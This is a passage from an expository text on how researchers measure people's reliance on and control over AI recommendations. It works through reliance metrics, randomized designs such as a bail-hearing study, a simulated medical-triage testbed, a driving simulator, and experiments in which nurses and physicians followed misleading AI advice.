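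An overall score can rise in an experiment even when participants get no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations improve "appropriate reliance", which covers both following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate pieces. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

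### Measures that need a first answer

When the officer accepts a correct recommendation, the measures so far don't show whether she followed the system or reached the same view herself. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking her to decide first, then showing her the recommendation and letting her revise her decision.

For numerical decisions they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

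Suppose an officer first sets a credit limit of 10,000 euros, the system recommends 20,000, and she settles on 14,000. She has moved 4,000 of the 10,000 euros towards the advice, so its weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The measure says how far the advice moved her, but not whether it was any good. If the right limit was 10,000 euros, any movement was a mistake. An average weight of 0.5 may also come from someone who always goes halfway or from someone who adopts half of the recommendations entirely and ignores the rest. And when the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero. (The version printed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of reliance measures, is upside down, so a person who ignored the advice would have no score.)

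In a yes-or-no task, the officer can only keep her first answer or switch:

switching = decisions changed to match the AI ÷ decisions that first disagreed with the AI

In the example of the loan officer who decided 100 old files alone, she and the system disagreed on 22 files. The system was right on 16 of these and she was right on six. Both were wrong on another four files. Suppose she then sees the recommendations and decides again. She switches to the system's answer on 12 of the 16 files where it was right and on four of the six where she was right, and keeps her first answer on the rest.

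She switched on 16 of 22 files, or 73%. If she had switched on ten of the 16 and all six of the others, the rate would have been the same, but she would have ended with 84 right decisions instead of 88. Like weight of advice, the switching rate doesn't measure whether the changes were for the better.

Counting how often her final decisions agree with the system would be even less informative. She agrees on 94 of the 100 files, but on 78 of those she had reached the same answer before seeing the system's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants' first answers matched the AI's in 89.38% of cases with right advice and 25.58% of cases with wrong advice. The study compared two ways of presenting the advice. In the raw figures, people agreed with right advice more often when it appeared alongside the task, but once the analysis accounted for the matching first answers,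 agreement with the AI was higher in the other condition.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that take the right answer into account. As Raees and Papangelis describe them, relative AI reliance concerns files on which the person was first wrong and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance concerns files on which she was first right and the AI was wrong:

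relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + wrong first answers kept despite right advice)

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ (right first answers kept despite wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

The officer's relative AI reliance is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 2 out of 6, or 33%. She usually follows the system's advice when it is right and her first answer was wrong, but she also usually follows it when her first answer was right and the advice is wrong. Both figures are needed because someone who never changes an answer scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance.

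Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed examples with explanations that pointed to features of the case, and with no explanation. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with features alone, but relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the direction of each effect is more certain than its size. Reporting only relative AI reliance could have made examples look like an improvement.

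A more serious problem for anyone studying control is that the ratios leave out every file on which the person's first answer agreed with the AI's, including those on which both were wrong. In the example, both were wrong on four files, and the officer corrected none of them. Relative self-reliance counts only the other six wrong recommendations, of which she resisted two. The system made ten errors in all, so her correction rate is 20%. As an officer's skill fades, the ratio leaves out more of the system's errors.

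Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study. An officer who has read the file and answered "approve" may defend her view in a way she would not if the AI's "refuse" had been on the screen from the start. In most workplaces the recommendation comes first, so these measures may overstate how well people there detect AI errors.

### Showing the recommendation at random

Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by randomly showing the recommendation on some cases and hiding it on others. The two groups of cases should then be alike on average, so any systematic difference in the decisions comes from the recommendation. Researchers can use this design to compare the decisions made by the person alone, the person with the AI, and the AI alone.

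If a panel has settled the right answer for every file, the experimenter can compare all three by scoring them directly. In real decisions the right answer is often unknown. For example, a lender doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, worked out how much a researcher can still learn in such cases.

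Suppose a bank shows officers the recommendation on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and hides it on another 1,000. With recommendations, officers approve 700 loans, of which 630 are repaid and 70 are not. Without them, they approve 680, of which 595 are repaid and 85 are not. Recommendations therefore reduce wrong approvals by 15. Wrong refusals can't be counted, but because the groups were chosen at random, about the same number of applicants in each would have repaid. If that number is 800, officers wrongly refused 170 applicants with recommendations and 205 without. If it is 850, they wrongly refused 220 and 255, which is also a difference of 35. The recommendations therefore prevented about 50 mistakes per 1,000 applications, although the total number of mistakes remains unknown.

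The calculation depends on conditions besides random assignment. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the officer's decision, so she must not tell the applicant about it if that could change how he behaves. Showing her the recommendation on one file must also not change her decisions on others. It could do so if she learns from the system and applies what she learned to files where the bank has hidden the recommendation.

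The third arrangement is harder to assess, because nobody lets the AI decide. Suppose the system would have approved 60 applicants whom the officers refused. Those applicants received no loans, so anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. The data therefore give only a range for the difference between the system and the officers, and the range narrows as the two agree more often.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests. It counted release without a deposit as a mistake if the person was then arrested for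 a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed a new crime after release without a deposit.

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the share of mistaken decisions. When the researchers separated the cases by what the formula recommended, they found no clear sign that the judge was choosing the right recommendations to override. Following the formula automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed alone.

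Whether that makes the judge better depends on how heavily one weighs each kind of mistake. The judge alone did better than the formula if an unnecessary bail order counted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new crime. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the formula at any weight the researchers tried. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. Their definition of a mistake is also limited to what would happen after a release, so it leaves out whether cash bail would have prevented the crime.

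The three-way comparison measures which arrangement makes fewer mistakes, not who controls the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) that found 53 articles reporting all three results. The person with the algorithm did best in only 16 of them. That is a poor record for joint decisions, but people did not necessarily lack control in the other 37. Officer A, for example, corrected most of her system's errors and still did worse than the system.

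The same random design can measure control if the researcher analyses the files with wrong recommendations separately. Suppose officers decide 60% of these files correctly when the recommendation is hidden and 30% when they can see it. Seeing the wrong recommendation has then lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. This method does not require officers to give an answer before they see the recommendation. However, because it measures an average over many decisions, it cannot identify the particular files on which an officer would have done better alone.

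### What studies choose to measure

Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which measures whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also requires people to give an answer before they see the advice. The other two followed Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who assess whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful and also classify the cases in which the person and the AI initially agreed.

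The example of the officer who decided 100 files twice shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives her score on each of the main measures and how many of the 22 studies used it.

| Measure | Calculation | Score | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 88 of 100 | 88% | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 94 of 100 | 94% | 8 |
| Switching | 16 of 22 | 73% | 8 |
| Accuracy after first disagreeing | 14 of 22 | 64% | 5 |
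| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 16 | 75% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 2 of 6 | 33% | 9 |
| Overreliance | 8 of 10, 4 of 6 or 4 of 22 | 80%, 67% or 18% | 13 |

Researchers can score overreliance in three ways, each with a different denominator. The traditional score is the share of wrong recommendations she accepted, which was eight out of ten. A stricter score counts only the files where she did worse than she would have alone. She had been right and the system wrong on six files, and she gave up her own answer on four of them. The formula in the review's appendix counts the same four files but divides them by all 22 disagreements. One study could therefore report 80% and another 18% for identical behaviour, and a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that the two groups of people behaved very differently.

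Accuracy is the most common measure in the review, although it cannot distinguish officer A from officer B. Thirteen studies measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, so some measured overreliance alone, and their results cannot show whether people had become more discerning or just more suspicious. The review's list of measures includes neither d' nor c. Many of the studies added questionnaires on topics such as trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis caution that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

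They recommend that researchers settle on common definitions. Until then, a study is most useful if it publishes the counts behind its percentages. A reader can calculate the correction rate, the false override rate, d' and c from the number of right and wrong recommendations and the number of each that people overrode. If the study also asked for first answers, a reader can calculate every score in the table from the counts for each combination of first answer, recommendation and final answer.

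## How does a simulated task test human control?

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Van Diggelen, 2023) describes human control as a relation between people, technology and the circumstances in which they work. To find out whether people have control over an AI system, researchers therefore have to watch people use it rather than examine the system alone. One way is to build a testbed, a simulated task in which researchers set the cases, the AI's behaviour and the person's powers, and record what happens.

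Van den Bosch and colleagues, at the Dutch research institute TNO, built a testbed around medical triage (deciding who gets which level of care). They ran the experiment in 2021 and published it in 2025. They mainly wanted to try out a set of measures for meaningful human control, but also to see how three ways of sharing the work between a person and an AI system scored on them.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

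The experiment took place during the second wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would have to turn patients away. The government had prepared a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds. Hospitals never had to use it, but the researchers assumed that the public debate about it would help participants take the task seriously.

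Each participant played a doctor in an emergency unit. Sixteen patients arrived at irregular intervals in each round, and the participant sent each one to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. Intensive care had three beds and the ward had six. Participants knew only that they would probably see between 12 and 20 patients. Patients got worse while they waited and could die before the participant decided where to send them. A participant who filled the last intensive-care bed too early might have none left for a sicker patient.

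Each patient's card listed symptom severity, fitness, age, gender, marital status, profession and a short life story. Participants also had a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines, which gave a health worker who had caught the virus on duty priority over a similar patient with another job. Where the guidelines gave no clear answer, participants could decide as they thought best.

Twenty-one people aged 19 to 47 took part. All had higher education, and none studied or worked in medicine, because the researchers wanted a uniform group.

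### Four rounds

Every participant did the first round alone, which gave the unaided baseline. They then did three rounds with an AI system, in random order, each using a different "team design pattern", a reusable description of how people and machines divide tasks, monitor one another and hand work over. Van der Waa and colleagues had described these three patterns for an earlier version of the testbed.

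In the advice round, the AI showed statistics about earlier patients and recommended a place for each new patient, but the participant made every decision. The researchers warned participants that the advice might contain errors because it came from data collected early in the pandemic.

In the division round, the participant and the AI each triaged some of the patients. The AI passed patients to the participant when their claims to a bed were nearly equal. It also alerted the participant whenever a shortage of beds forced it to offer a patient less care than its rule specified, and the participant could then take over that patient.

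In the instruction round, the AI triaged all sixteen patients by itself, following a rule that the researchers had adjusted to each participant's values. To learn these values, they had asked each participant after the unaided round whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count when beds are scarce and, if so, who should come first.

The rule gave patients one, two or three points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms, and fitness and the four social factors together could add or subtract up to one more. Patients with at least three points went to intensive care, those with at least two went to the ward, and the rest went home. If a participant had favoured older people, women, married people and health workers, a single 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness would score 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the AI would send him home. A married 62-year-old nurse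 with the same symptoms and fitness would score 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and get a ward bed.

### Subjective, normative and moral control

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components. For the loan officer at the bank, these would roughly be her sense that she is in charge, her ability to keep decisions within the bank's lending policy, and her ability to make decisions reflect her own view of what is right.

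The researchers measured **subjective control**, or felt control, in two ways after each round. Participants used a five-point scale to rate four statements about keeping an overview, time pressure, whether they had decided appropriately for most patients, and whether their decisions had distributed care well. They then saw four randomly chosen patients again and said how content they were with the decision about each.

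**Normative control** is the ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority. The researchers measured it as the share of decisions that complied with the guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience reviewed all 64 patient cards and judged whether intensive care, the ward and home treatment would each comply for that patient.

**Moral control** is the ability to make the team act on the person's own values. The researchers compared each decision with the participant's stated values. If a participant had favoured married patients, sending one to intensive care scored +1, sending one to the ward scored 0 and sending one home scored −1. They averaged the scores over the round.

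### What the participants did

The table compares the four rounds on each measure. χ² and F are larger when the rounds differ more relative to the variation in the data. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the rounds did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Component | Measure | Difference between rounds |
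|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Self-rated control | χ²(3) = 6.17, not significant |
| Subjective control | Contentment with recalled decisions | χ²(3) = 3.74, not significant |
| Normative control | Compliance with guidelines | F(3, 60) = 18.79, p < 0.05 |
| Moral control | Agreement with stated values | F(3, 18) = 2.49, p = 0.09 |

Across all rounds, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest in the division round, followed by the advice round. It was significantly higher in the division round than in the advice round (t(20) = 3.31), the unaided round (t = 5.58) and the instruction round (t = 8.37). Compliance was lowest in the unaided round, but not significantly lower than in the instruction round (t = 1.57). More patients also survived in the advice and division rounds than in the other two, according to a simple model of patients' health for which the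 researchers claim no medical validity.

A score of 54% may be better than it looks, because nobody could have reached 100% if there were too few beds. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds the hospital had. Suppose the guidelines require intensive care for six of the 16 patients in a round, but there are only three intensive-care beds. At least three decisions must then break the guidelines, so the best possible score is 13 out of 16, or 81%. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not report the best possible score for each round. They also describe participants who sent a very ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone in worse condition, which may have been good judgement but counted as a violation.

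Participants' ratings of their control did not differ significantly between rounds. Their contentment with the decisions they recalled averaged 3.1, which Van den Bosch and colleagues take as a sign that participants felt in control. If the scale ran from one to five, as in the questionnaire, 3.1 is barely above the midpoint. Many also told the experimenter that the task was difficult, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing.

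Participants' decisions showed no relation to the values they had stated. The average scores for the four rounds ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 and overall did not differ significantly from zero.

Some other ratings did differ. Participants reported less "moral load", the effort of weighing moral principles, in the instruction round than in any other. They also liked this arrangement least and found it least believable.

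### Do the measures work?

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that measuring subjective, normative and moral control can be a practical way to assess meaningful human control. They judge the measures by whether they are easy to collect, are sensitive enough to detect differences between arrangements, and cover different aspects of control. They acknowledge that their measure of moral control was not sensitive enough.

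The measures were fairly easy to collect, because the questionnaires were simple and the nurse needed about three hours. A better version would take more work, because experts would have to judge each decision considering how many beds were left at that moment. Van den Bosch and colleagues also think several experts would do better than one.

The claim that the measures of subjective control were sensitive is harder to accept. Van den Bosch and colleagues support it by noting that participants found the instruction round less believable, less engaging and less morally demanding. Those ratings are informative, but they do not measure control. The two measures the researchers had chosen for subjective control showed no significant difference. They also conclude that people were more likely to be discontented with decisions the AI had made. Contentment was lowest in the instruction round, but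 the difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants may have felt more in control in some rounds than in others, even though the study found no significant difference. With 21 people, a comparison of two rounds has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is fairly large, roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. The result for self-rated control corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, so a larger study might well have found a significant difference.

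The questionnaire may also have measured the wrong things, because none of its four statements was about whether the participant could steer or stop the AI. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. A participant with no influence over the AI could still agree that care had been well distributed, and another might take "my decisions" to exclude the AI's.

Guideline compliance differed between rounds, but the design leaves the cause uncertain. The practice session covered only the controls, and everyone then did the unaided round first, so participants made their first triage decisions in the baseline round. Some of the improvement in the advice and division rounds may therefore come from practice. Practice is less likely to explain the differences among the three rounds with an AI, because their order was random.

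Differences between the patients could also have affected all the comparisons. The researchers made four sets of sixteen patients and assigned one set to each round, so every participant saw the same patients in the division round and a different set in the advice round. They describe the sets as similar, but if the division round happened to have fewer patients who needed intensive care, compliance would have been higher there whatever the arrangement. Randomizing the order of the rounds does not correct for this, but rotating the sets between arrangements would have separated the effect of the patients from the effect of the AI.

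The moral measure also failed to detect participants' values in the instruction round. The AI applied each participant's stated values by design in that round, so the average score should have been positive, but it was slightly negative (−0.14). One reason may be that each stated value changed a patient's score by at most 0.2 points, while each step in severity changed it by a full point. The scoring method may also have contributed, because a participant who favours married people only when two patients are equally ill could lose a point on the measure for sending home a married patient with mild symptoms.

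Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the way they asked about values. They suspect that a few direct questions did not make people think hard enough, and propose putting them in situations where they would have to act on their values. That may help, but the result from the instruction round suggests that the scoring needs work too. The experiment provides little evidence of whether people acted on their values.

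Van den Bosch and colleagues also advise caution in applying the results to real medical work. The participants were learning triage and learning to work with an unfamiliar AI at the same time, and the researchers think people with medical training might have exercised better control.

### Following the guidelines without having control

Like accuracy, guideline compliance can be high even when the person has no control. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise this and call compliance a weak measure of normative control, though they think sustained compliance usually demonstrates such control.

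The study's own results give reason to doubt that compliance scores show whether a person was in charge. The participant made every decision in the unaided round and none in the instruction round, yet compliance did not differ significantly between the two.

Compliance was highest in the division round, but the score combines the participants' decisions with the AI's, and the published results do not separate them. Participants may have handled the hard cases well, but the AI's decisions on easy cases may also have raised the score. In the instruction round, the AI used much the same rule but could not pass difficult patients to a person, and the score was low. This suggests that people contributed something in the division round, although the two rounds also had different patients.

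The simulated task does not test tracking, which is whether the decisions depended on the person's reasons. Agreement with a guideline or with the person's values cannot show this, because the same decision may have several causes. For example, a participant who favours young patients and an AI that favours fit ones will often choose the same people.

The advice round came closest to such a test, because participants saw recommendations that might be wrong and could reject them. Van den Bosch and colleagues did not report how many recommendations were wrong or how often participants recognised a wrong one, so there is no detection rate. They could still have calculated a correction rate and a false override rate, because the nurse had already judged every possible decision for every patient. They could have marked each recommendation as compliant or not and counted how often participants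 changed each kind.

The experiment also tested only a limited form of advance instruction, which weakens the inference by van den Bosch and colleagues that control exercised beforehand contributes little. Participants gave their instructions by answering at most eight short questions, and they could not see the results and revise their answers. In the original design by van der Waa and colleagues, people would instruct the AI again after each task and correct its mistakes. The TNO experiment therefore does not settle whether the fuller instructions that Baum and colleagues propose, with regular inspection and revision, would give people control.

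### Felt control in a driving simulator

A 2026 experiment with partially automated cars allows a more direct comparison between drivers' sense of control and their behaviour. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook traffic on a two-lane road. The car controlled its speed and steered along a path the researchers had recorded beforehand. In every automated trial, that path led towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to steer away to avoid a crash.

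The drivers used two kinds of steering. With shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time. With traded control, the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough and took over again after the driver relaxed. After each trial, drivers rated, among other things, whether they had had enough control and whether the car had understood their intentions.

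The researchers predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behavior, and the data confirmed one. Drivers who fought the automation more at the wheel felt less understood by it (p = 0.001). Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported feeling more in control (p = 0.014). This second result is less secure because it would not be significant after the usual correction for testing 15 predictions.

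It is not clear why slower drivers would feel more in control. Drivers reacted faster with shared control and seemed to feel more in control with it, which does not fit the possible explanation that confidence made the slower drivers complacent. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that someone who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge.

Drivers also rated how well they felt the car understood them. Because the car followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone, these ratings reflected how comfortably the steering happened to match what they wanted to do, not any understanding by the car.

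Felt control and behaviour mostly did not agree in the driving study, where drivers who felt more in control reacted more slowly. The triage study suggests the same mismatch, since compliance with the guidelines differed between rounds but self-rated control did not change significantly. Both studies were small and used simplified automation, and steering a car is a different task from judging a recommendation. They are still a good reason not to accept people's reports of control as evidence that they have it.

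In one respect, the driving study is a better test of actual control than the triage task. The researchers knew when the automation would fail and what would happen if the driver did nothing, so they could attribute avoiding the motorcyclist to the driver. In the triage task, a decision that followed the guidelines could have come from the person, the AI or both.

### What a testbed adds to asking people

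A questionnaire or interview records what people noticed and remember. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that their participants had to rate an experience afterwards and may have had trouble recalling how a decision had felt. A testbed also records what people did, in cases where the researchers have a standard to compare it with.

The earlier triage study by van der Waa and colleagues shows how far what people say about an AI's explanations can differ from how they use them. The researchers gave the task to healthcare professionals, asked them to think aloud as they worked, and interviewed them. The AI explained its recommendations and decisions. Afterwards the professionals said the explanations were useful, but they had hardly used them during the task, perhaps because they were short of time or trusted the AI too much. Interviews alone might have led a designer to conclude that the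 explanations were helping the professionals check the AI.

In a simulation, researchers can also repeat the same situation and change one part of it at a time. If compliance changes, they have evidence of an influence that participants may not have noticed. Such comparisons are not possible in a workplace. A hospital cannot send the same patients through three arrangements to see which works best, and it would be too dangerous to let a real car steer at a motorcyclist to test whether the driver reacts.

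Interviews are still needed to find out what people experienced. The professionals in the earlier study reported less control, and felt less responsible, when the consequences of decisions came much later, which a record of their decisions could not have shown. Such a record also cannot show why someone ignored an explanation or sent a very ill patient to the ward.

But a testbed measures control only if it includes cases in which following the AI leads to a different result from using one's own judgement. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021) did this in a similar pandemic triage task by giving some participants a biased AI adviser, and found that these participants did not resist its bias.

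## What do people do when the recommendation is wrong?

Researchers who plant an AI system's errors, or know in advance where they are, can count how often people follow them. In most such experiments, people follow many of the errors, including some they would have avoided on their own. But the results vary widely, and some professionals reject most of the wrong advice they get.

### Nurses and an early warning system

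Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested how an early warning system changes nurses' judgement of patients. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* and explained it for general readers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates, according to *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025).

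Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. All four displays used in the study showed the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. The first had no AI. The second added the AI's prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. The third added annotations that highlighted relevant data, and the fourth added both. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

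Compared with working without AI, nurses did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

These percentages measure how much a prediction changed nurses' concern, not how many more or fewer mistakes they made. The change is relative to how well nurses distinguished emergency patients from other patients without AI. Suppose that, without AI, nurses give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A prediction that makes nurses 60% better moves their rating 1.8 points in the right direction. One that makes them 100% worse moves it three points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient gets the 4 that nurses would normally give someone in no danger. At 120% worse, the rating falls below 4.

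The system could still look good on average. If every prediction were either among the best or among the worst, and we take the middle of each range, the AI would improve judgements overall as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore miss the patients the system harms. This is one reason Morey and his colleagues want tests to report good, mediocre and poor AI performance separately.

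According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm struggled with cases that nurses found easy on their own, but its misleading predictions on those cases led nurses to rate emergencies as non-emergencies and non-emergencies as emergencies. This is overreliance in the strict sense, because the nurses would have done better alone. It also suggests that people won't necessarily catch a system's errors just because they are good at the cases it gets wrong.

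Adding annotations to a prediction did not significantly change the results, and annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions but weaker. Nurses followed wrong predictions even when the annotated data did not support them. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. The researchers conclude that the AI changed how nurses thought about patients, and that the nurses had neither stopped trying nor deliberately left the decision to the AI. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second, because a rating of concern is a poor measure of the effort behind it. The findings also apply more to students than to experienced nurses. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but only 12 of the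 462 participants held a licence. Nurses on a ward can also look at the patient, which nobody in the experiment could do.

### A landing computer that fails in certain weather

People who can't judge each recommendation might still learn when a system tends to fail. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes a testbed relevant to this question. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path or abort. They saw six charts of the path, including its heating and acceleration, and gave a first answer. An "AI Mission Computer" then gave its own answer, and the participant made the final decision.

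The researchers recruited novices online and gave each ten landings. One group of 90 worked with a computer that was always right. Another 90 worked with one that was right 60% of the time and failed in specific weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal. Within each group, some participants saw only the six charts. Others first saw information about the satellites, the weather and the probe's angle of entry, and some of those participants also had to answer questions about it.

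Participants' final answers agreed with the always-correct computer about 90% of the time, with or without the extra information. Those without the information had changed more of their answers to match the computer's. A test that used only this computer would have shown no difference in final decisions between people who understood the situation and people who did not.

When the computer was unreliable, participants who had more information accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations (p = 0.0006), but even they accepted about 40% of them. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), combined some of these results with new groups who received a one-sentence explanation of the computer's answer, for a total of 180 participants. People with neither background information nor an explanation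 got about 70% of their final decisions right, and people with either or both got about 80% right. Every group did better than the 60% they would have scored by always following the computer.

Participants resisted some of the computer's errors, but they may not have learned that it was unreliable. They gave their own answer first, so they could reject a wrong recommendation just by keeping a correct answer. Their ratings of the computer's capabilities stayed slightly positive.

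It is even less clear whether participants learned which conditions made the computer fail. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that background information helped people identify those conditions, but they do not report asking participants what the conditions were. A participant who had seen a storm near the landing site might reject advice to land because the storm looked dangerous, without noticing that the computer did badly in storms. People who saw only the charts could not find this pattern because they never saw the weather. The others met about four failures each, and nobody told them whether their decisions in the scored rounds were right. The experiment therefore shows that people catch more errors when they can see the relevant facts, but not whether they can learn when a system is likely to fail.

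The result may also be optimistic, because Srivastava and colleagues designed the errors so that novices could detect them. A loan officer has no guarantee that she can detect the mistakes her system makes.

### Physicians given faulty diagnoses

Large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a question, can present a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested how this affects doctors. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included training in critically evaluating AI output.

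Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the answers on the choice of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

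Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The effect on the cases with errors was probably larger than 14 points, because the scores average all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered the physicians' scores by about 28 points on each case that had one. Scores fell even though the physicians were free to ignore the model. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a short summary of the trial.

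The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that the faulty recommendations made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the good advice the second group did not get. The trial gives good evidence that planted errors lowered physicians' scores, but weaker evidence of overreliance in the strict sense. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

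### Wrong answers with citations

An experiment with an unaided baseline fills part of this gap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. The researchers used exam-style questions with known answers, so they could identify the errors their system, CORA, made by itself, and they did not plant any. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and gives its answer with links to the sources it found.

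Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They replaced 110 wrong answers with right ones and 23 right answers with wrong ones.

The published counts are detailed enough to work out how the physicians' final answers compared with CORA's:

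| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, a correction rate of 34%. They ended with a wrong answer on 67 of the 644 questions that CORA had answered correctly, a false override rate of about 10%. Their accuracy improved by nearly 12 percentage points, even though they left two thirds of the system's errors uncorrected.

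In this experiment, physicians caught CORA's errors only on questions they had already answered correctly by themselves. They had first given the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases where CORA's recommendation was wrong, and they kept it 31 times and gave it up 17 times. In the other 44 cases, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and no physician found the right answer after reading CORA's answer and its sources.

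Whether CORA's sources appeared to support its answer seems to have strongly affected physicians' decisions. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. Apparent support helped when CORA was right. Physicians then adopted its answer in 76.9% of the cases they had first got wrong, compared with 34.0% when no source seemed supportive.

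The experiment does not show that citations cause physicians to give in to errors, because it did not vary the citations at random. Physicians judged for themselves how well the sources supported CORA's answer, and those already inclined to believe the answer may have read the sources more generously. Some questions may also have been harder, which would make physicians less sure of their own answers and the sources more persuasive. The groups of 25 and 23 cases are small, but the difference between them is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

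### Cognitive surrender

People without professional knowledge of a task may be even more likely to adopt an AI's answer. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

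Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose that AI now works as a "System 3" outside the brain. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's output with little scrutiny and lets it override both intuition and deliberation.

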